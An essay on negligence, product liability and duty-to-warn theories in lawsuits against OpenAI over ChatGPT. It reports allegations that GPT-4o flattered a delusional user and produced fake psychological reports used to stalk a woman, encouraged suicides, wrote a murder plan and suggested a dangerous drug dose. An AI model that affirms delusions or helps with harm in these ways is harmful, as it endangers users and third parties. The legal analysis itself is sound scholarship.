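In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in April, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT helped her former boyfriend stalk her. The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, had come to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, allegedly encouraged the belief, told him that powerful people were watching him and rated him "a level 10 in sanity". After Doe left him, the model produced dozens of documents that looked like psychological reports. One gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. He sent such reports to her family, friends and clients.

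OpenAI's automated system shut down the man's account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". The company rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised. In November Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. An employee called the report "extremely serious and troubling", but Doe heard nothing more. The man's messages escalated to death threats, and police arrested him in January 2026.

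Doe's lawyers accuse OpenAI of both harmful acts and failures to act. They say it acted wrongly by designing GPT-4o without earlier rules that required the model to refuse harmful requests and reject false premises, and by restoring the account. They also say it failed to investigate Doe's report, restrict the account or warn her. None of the negligence claims relies on a special relationship. Her lawyers instead plead that OpenAI owes a duty to "foreseeable victims" in how it designs, monitors and controls ChatGPT.

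The first claim is for negligent entrustment, which makes someone liable for supplying a thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The theory suits Doe because it lets her allege that OpenAI kept supplying a user with ChatGPT, rather than that it failed to ban him. Restoring his account seems to fit that description especially well. She must still persuade a court that a rule developed for things like cars and guns covers access to software.

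Doe also has a fairly good answer on the baseline, at least for the harassment. She told OpenAI that the man could not have produced so much material, or made it look so authoritative, without ChatGPT. Proving what the chatbot did to his beliefs may be harder, because she has no direct access to his conversations and her lawyers have pieced them together from what he sent her. Also, section 7 of the Restatement covers physical harm, and her injuries are mainly distress and damage to her reputation.

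The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow alleges that OpenAI created a risk, but the company answers as if she had alleged only a failure to warn.

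If the federal court applies *McCain*, OpenAI's first point may not be enough. Under *McCain*, duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a general and foreseeable danger, not on whether the defendant could foresee a particular man's plan. OpenAI's ignorance of the gunman's intentions matters more to whether the company was careless and whether it proximately caused the deaths. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment, which the widow says cannot shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

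A later suit alleges even more direct help. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit claims that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. A plaintiff who can prove this has little need to argue about warnings.

### Procedural wins

Some rulings against OpenAI can be mistaken for decisions on duty. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of his estate. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause or dismiss the federal case because it largely overlapped with the state case.

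Seeborg refused to halt the federal case on 13 April 2026. The plaintiff's lawyers at Hagens Berman announced "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to misread, because he had decided only that the state case might not resolve everything in the federal one. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to her son's suicide. Both cases involve the same conversations, but a court could find a duty in one and not in the other.

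On the same day, a state judge in Doe's case temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's existing account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) had asked the judge to bar the man from ChatGPT and to make OpenAI ensure that he had not opened new accounts. A judge may consider a plaintiff's chances of winning before making such an order, but the order does not settle whether the defendant owed her a duty. The coordination of the twelve California cases settled even less, since the judge in those cases put them on hold until a trial judge could take over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports.

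### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account the previous June. People at the company discussed telling the police but decided against it. According to Lior, OpenAI said that the conversations did not show evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, which was its threshold. Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account.

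Victims and families sued in California, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter. Thirty more suits followed in September after mediation broke down, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

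This is the hardest of the cases for the risk-creation argument. Doe complains that OpenAI gave a dangerous man his account back, but here OpenAI took the account away, and the central complaint is that it then didn't tell the police. That silence did not increase the danger, even if a report might have reduced it, so the plaintiffs need to show that ChatGPT had helped create the danger.

Whether the plaintiffs need to establish an affirmative duty depends on what ChatGPT wrote. When Lior discussed the case in April, neither OpenAI nor the authorities had released the exact conversations. If the chatbot encouraged Van Rootselaar or helped her plan, the plaintiffs can treat OpenAI's silence as a failure to contain a danger it had helped to create. If she only revealed violent thoughts to it, OpenAI was in much the same position as a passer-by who sees someone drowning in a pond, and the plaintiffs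 would need an affirmative duty like the one the therapists had in *Tarasoff*. The rejected recommendation makes OpenAI's decision look worse but does not create that duty, because considering a rescue does not oblige anyone to attempt one.

The plaintiffs can also argue that, through the second account, OpenAI went on providing ChatGPT to someone it had already judged too dangerous to use it. This resembles the entrustment claim in Doe's case, but OpenAI restored the stalker's account deliberately, whereas Van Rootselaar evaded a ban. The plaintiffs would have to show both that OpenAI knew or should have known who was behind the new account and that her use of it made the attack more likely.

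OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss these suits in September. Its reported argument is about where the trials should take place. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company as saying that courts and jurors in British Columbia are best placed to judge issues of local law, including policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation. If the judge agrees, a Canadian court could decide the case without applying American duty law.

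## What does the choice of theory change?

A plaintiff does not have to pick one theory at the start. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a San Francisco complaint, combines product liability claims over ChatGPT's design and warnings with a negligent undertaking claim, which depends on an affirmative duty. The choice still matters because the theories differ in whom they protect, which defendants they cover and what precautions they require.

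### Three theories and four cases

Under negligent risk creation, anyone who suffers physical harm can sue, including people who never used the chatbot. Plaintiffs can sue anyone whose carelessness helped create the danger, such as the company that trained the model or another company that built an app on it. They have to show that the victim was in more danger than they would have been without the chatbot, which may be hard if it also helped the victim. The duty covers the defendant's whole conduct, so reasonable care may mean safer training, better testing or closing a dangerous user's account.

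Bystanders can also sue over a design defect, but only businesses that sell or distribute the product are liable. The jury examines the chatbot more than the company's behaviour. Under one California test, explained by Justice Groban in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), the jury weighs how likely and how serious the danger was against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. According to Chief Justice Guerrero's concurrence, once a plaintiff relying on strict liability proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. This rule helps plaintiffs, who would have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. Product liability can require a safer design or a better warning to users, but it does not normally require anyone to call the police.

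An affirmative duty protects fewer people. The plaintiff must have a special relationship with the provider or face danger from somebody who has one, as Tatiana Tarasoff did. The duty may also arise because the provider undertook to protect the plaintiff, for example by promising to alert parents when a child talks about suicide. The usual defendant is the company that runs the service, since a developer that never deals with users has no relationship with them. But plaintiffs don't have to show that the chatbot made anything worse. They can sue the company for failing to warn or intervene if it knew or should have known of the danger.

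| Case | Negligent risk creation | Design defect | Affirmative duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages its user's suicide | The family can sue if the replies increased the danger and reasonable care would have prevented them. | The family can sue if the chatbot is a product and a safer design would have prevented the replies. | The family needs this theory only if they can't prove that the chatbot made things worse. |
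| A chatbot helps its user plan an attack on others | The victims can sue, but the provider will blame the attacker's crime. | The victims can sue as bystanders if the provider could foresee the misuse. | The victims need a relationship between provider and attacker like the one in *Tarasoff*. |
| A provider's staff flag a dangerous user and stay silent | The victims lose unless the provider helped create the danger. | The victims lose unless a defect in the chatbot contributed to the attack. | The victims can sue over the silence itself, if a court recognises the duty. |
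| Someone else alters a developer's downloadable model | The victims can sue the developer for a careless release, as well as whoever altered the model. | The claim against the developer is weak, because it may not count as a seller and the alteration may be to blame. | The claim fits a company that runs the altered model for users, not the original developer. |

### When there is no product

A judge may dismiss the product claims at the start. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), young people alleged that they had become addicted to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and had suffered depression, eating disorders and self-harm. Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not products under product liability law, but she allowed an ordinary negligence claim and a claim that Meta had concealed facts. The other claims in the 13-count complaint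 failed, including one for negligent undertaking.

The plaintiffs could therefore keep challenging the same features, such as endless feeds, notifications at disruptive hours and the lack of proper age checks. Their case survived, but they lost the help with proof that strict liability gives. If a California judge took the same view of chatbots, the suicide suits could survive in the same way.

Some of what AI developers do involves no sale or distribution. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability and lists four activities that tend to fall outside product liability: storing and transmitting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), releasing a model openly, giving selected outsiders private access, and using a model inside the company. If thieves take the weights from a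 badly guarded server and use the model to attack a hospital, the developer has sold nothing, but a court can still ask whether the developer took reasonable care in guarding the server.

Open release is a closer case. Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to discuss suicide methods, and a small company removes the refusals and offers the result as a companion app. In a product claim, the developer can argue that it gave the model away and that the harmful version was not the one it released. In a negligence claim, the jury can ask whether the developer should have expected the alteration, and whether it could have made the model harder to alter or kept the weights private.

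A California plaintiff who persuades a judge that a chatbot is a product may face another problem if the chatbot is not defective. The *Gilead* decision of August 2026 concerned whether a manufacturer can owe a duty in negligence when its product has no defect. The plaintiffs had taken an HIV drug that allegedly damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that the drug was not defective, but said that Gilead had delayed a safer one to protect its profits. An appeals court let the negligence claim proceed, but the California Supreme Court reversed.

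Groban, writing for the majority, had "significant doubts" about such a duty because it would let plaintiffs avoid the established tests for a defect. But he left the question open and decided the case on the *Rowland* policy factors. Gilead had compared the two drugs in 30 people for two weeks, and he reasoned that no manufacturer could know from early trials that a new drug was safer. He also feared that a duty would draw money away from work on diseases that have no treatment.

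Guerrero would have held that a plaintiff must always prove a defect. Justice Kruger, joined by two colleagues, shared Guerrero's scepticism and stressed that the majority had assumed a broader duty only for the sake of argument. Justice Evans, the lone dissenter, accused the majority of giving drug makers "sweeping immunity".

OpenAI could use *Gilead* against Jane Doe, the woman whose stalker got his ChatGPT account back. It could argue that restoring the account may have been careless but did not make ChatGPT defective. Doe could reply that the drug plaintiffs were complaining about a product Gilead had not yet released, while she is complaining about a service OpenAI chose to keep supplying to a particular man. The difference is real, and Groban himself repeated the entire-conduct rule. But the court's doubts about negligence without a defect are broad enough to make her position uncertain.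 A provider that uses this defence will find it awkward to argue as well that its chatbot is not a product.

### Design claims and speech

Kuhl's social media rulings depended on a distinction between the platforms' features and the posts they displayed. Because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for users' posts, the plaintiffs had to blame the features. A girl with an eating disorder, for example, would have to blame the endless feed rather than the dieting videos it showed her. In a later ruling, *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024), Kuhl recalled that several negligence theories had survived Section 230, although parts of the complaint seemed to seek liability for publishing other people's content.

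She later let experts testify that some posts harm children, as long as the plaintiffs did not try "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist" (Mekelburg, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*). In November 2025 she again rejected the Section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, "vigorously" disagreed with her original ruling and wondered whether it would survive an appeal.

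Plaintiffs in chatbot cases need the distinction less under Section 230, because a chatbot composes its own replies. A Section 230 defence is more plausible if the chatbot only reproduced something from a website.

The First Amendment, by contrast, can protect the provider's own speech. It can defeat a negligence claim as easily as a product claim, since damages for protected speech punish that speech. Describing the claim as one about design helps the plaintiff, as it did in Garcia's case, but also limits what the plaintiff can complain about. A family's claim that the company should have trained the model not to encourage suicide is about a design choice, but a court can hardly assess it without judging the model's replies.

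A claim that staff should have alerted the police mostly avoids this difficulty, because it concerns what the company did with information it had. But it is also the claim most likely to require an affirmative duty.

### Distress without physical injury

Section 7 of the Restatement covers physical harm, which includes suicide and self-injury. Section 47 is narrower and covers people whose only injury is serious emotional harm. It allows a negligence claim if the defendant put the plaintiff in immediate danger of bodily harm and that danger caused the distress. Otherwise, the negligence must have occurred in certain activities, undertakings or relationships where it is especially likely to cause serious distress. Traditional examples include mishandling a relative's body and wrongly telling someone that a relative has died. A plaintiff with only emotional harm may therefore need to show a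 relationship that a physically injured plaintiff would not.

This rule could decide *Hebert v. OpenAI* if the court follows the Restatement. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued without a lawyer in May 2026. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, he alleges that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm between March and August 2025. In the worst episode, in May 2025, GPT-4o allegedly told him to lock down his home while he had a gun. He also says OpenAI ignored four written notices about suicide.

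The episode with the gun might satisfy section 47 if it put him in immediate danger and that danger caused his distress. For the other months, he would need to show that using a chatbot is the kind of activity or relationship the section covers. His product claims may not avoid the problem, since product liability also mainly covers injury to people's bodies and property. He has also pleaded intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct but not physical danger.

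Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to emotional and economic injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A user whom a chatbot threatened or blackmailed would have a strong claim under this proposal. Hebert's claim would be less certain, because a court would have to decide what wrong a person would commit by feeding someone's fears.

### Who caused the death?

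A plaintiff who establishes a duty still has to prove breach, causation and scope of liability. Breach may be hard to prove because outsiders know little about how a company trained and tested its model. Ramakrishnan proposes letting plaintiffs reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could expect.

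Providers will also argue that the user's own decision caused the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the causal chain, except when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental state in which the person could not control himself. The Restatement's approach favours plaintiffs more, because the test is whether the harm resulted from the risks that made the conduct careless. If encouraging a suicidal user is careless because he may kill himself, his suicide meets that test.

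The suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, alleges that ChatGPT pushed him to end his life during a final exchange lasting hours. The Tech Justice Law Project says the complaint adds claims for aiding and encouraging suicide and for negligence per se, which treats a violation of a criminal law, here the law of manslaughter, as carelessness. If the law forbids encouraging suicide, a defendant who did so can hardly argue that it did not cause the death. But the plaintiffs must first show that a company can break such a law through replies that no employee wrote or approved.

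Crimes against other people raise a similar problem. Groban distinguished later acts that are independent of the defendant's negligence from acts that derive from it. Law360 reported a suit over a North Carolina murder plot in which ChatGPT allegedly wrote the plan. If it did, the user's crime would derive at least partly from what the provider's system did. An attack by someone who had asked a chatbot only for a town's opening hours would be independent of what the system did.

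An affirmative duty weakens the defendant's argument that someone else's act broke the causal chain, but it often makes causation harder to prove. A therapist who must protect a patient's intended victim cannot avoid liability by pointing out that the patient committed the crime. But the victim's family must show that a warning would have made a difference, and a warning does not always prevent the harm. In Tarasoff, the campus police heard about Poddar but let him go.

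### Lior's duty to protect

Lior thinks a duty to protect could be an alternative or a complement to product liability. Courts could ask what the people at the company knew and what they did about it. In Gavalas's case, they might ask why nobody acted on the flags. They would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, or trace a harmful reply to a defect inside a model that nobody fully understands. Lior would consider extending the duty to users who threaten only themselves, and suggests that adults could name an emergency contact.

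She also argues that the duty may suit AI companies better than therapists, who owe their patients confidentiality, because privacy rules for software are weaker. This is the least convincing part of her case, because many people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and disclosure harms them just as much when legal protection is weak. She reports that even for therapists, only 29 states impose a mandatory duty, while another 17 permit a warning without requiring one.

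The first objection on her own list is that violence is hard to predict, even for trained therapists. In an example with invented numbers, 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. An automated system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Human reviewers then dismiss 99 per cent of the false flags and keep 90 per cent of the correct ones, which leaves 81 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones. Suspending all their accounts might be reasonable, but sending the police to the homes of 1,000 innocent people is much harder to defend.

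Unlike Poddar, a user who writes about violence in general may have no identifiable target, so there may also be nobody to warn. And a broad duty could push companies into reading millions of private conversations, which governments might then obtain. Lior would therefore begin with a narrow duty, limited to conversations a company's automated systems have already flagged. She expects companies would keep the rest inaccessible to their staff.

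A narrower duty, however, gives a company more reason not to monitor conversations. If the duty covers only flagged conversations, a provider can reduce its exposure to liability by flagging fewer. Lior replies that courts would probably not accept wilful blindness as an excuse once the dangers are well known. That reply works for a company that switches off its monitoring, but less well for one that never improves it. Ramakrishnan similarly thinks that tort liability in general will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Basing the duty on risk creation doesn't remove the problem, but it reduces it, because a provider whose chatbot endangers people may be careless if it fails to monitor the chatbot.

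### Learning from pharmacists

A 2026 proposal would model a chatbot provider's duty on that of pharmacists rather than therapists. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacist overrode a computer alert about a customer's drug allergy, and the Illinois Supreme Court recognised a narrow duty to warn because the pharmacy already had the information. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous prescription if the customer keeps coming back much too early. A chatbot provider would similarly have to act on what a user had told its chatbot, but would not have to search other conversations or report anyone. The provider could often meet this duty by having the chatbot warn the user.

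The proposal's main example is Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. In May 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked whether Xanax would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose, and he died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his body. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. If they can prove that the suggestion contributed to his death, they have little need to rely on a pharmacist's duty, because suggesting a dose creates a risk.

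The analogy adds more when a chatbot leaves something out. Suppose a user lists two medicines and asks only how to store them. The chatbot answers correctly but does not mention that taking them together could kill him. He is no worse off than if he had never asked, so risk creation probably does not cover the omission. But a pharmacist who knew about both medicines might have to warn him.

Pharmacists are licensed professionals who deal with their own customers, though, and a court that sees a chatbot as closer to a reference book may refuse to impose the same duty on its provider. A warning to the user also would not protect someone the user intends to attack.
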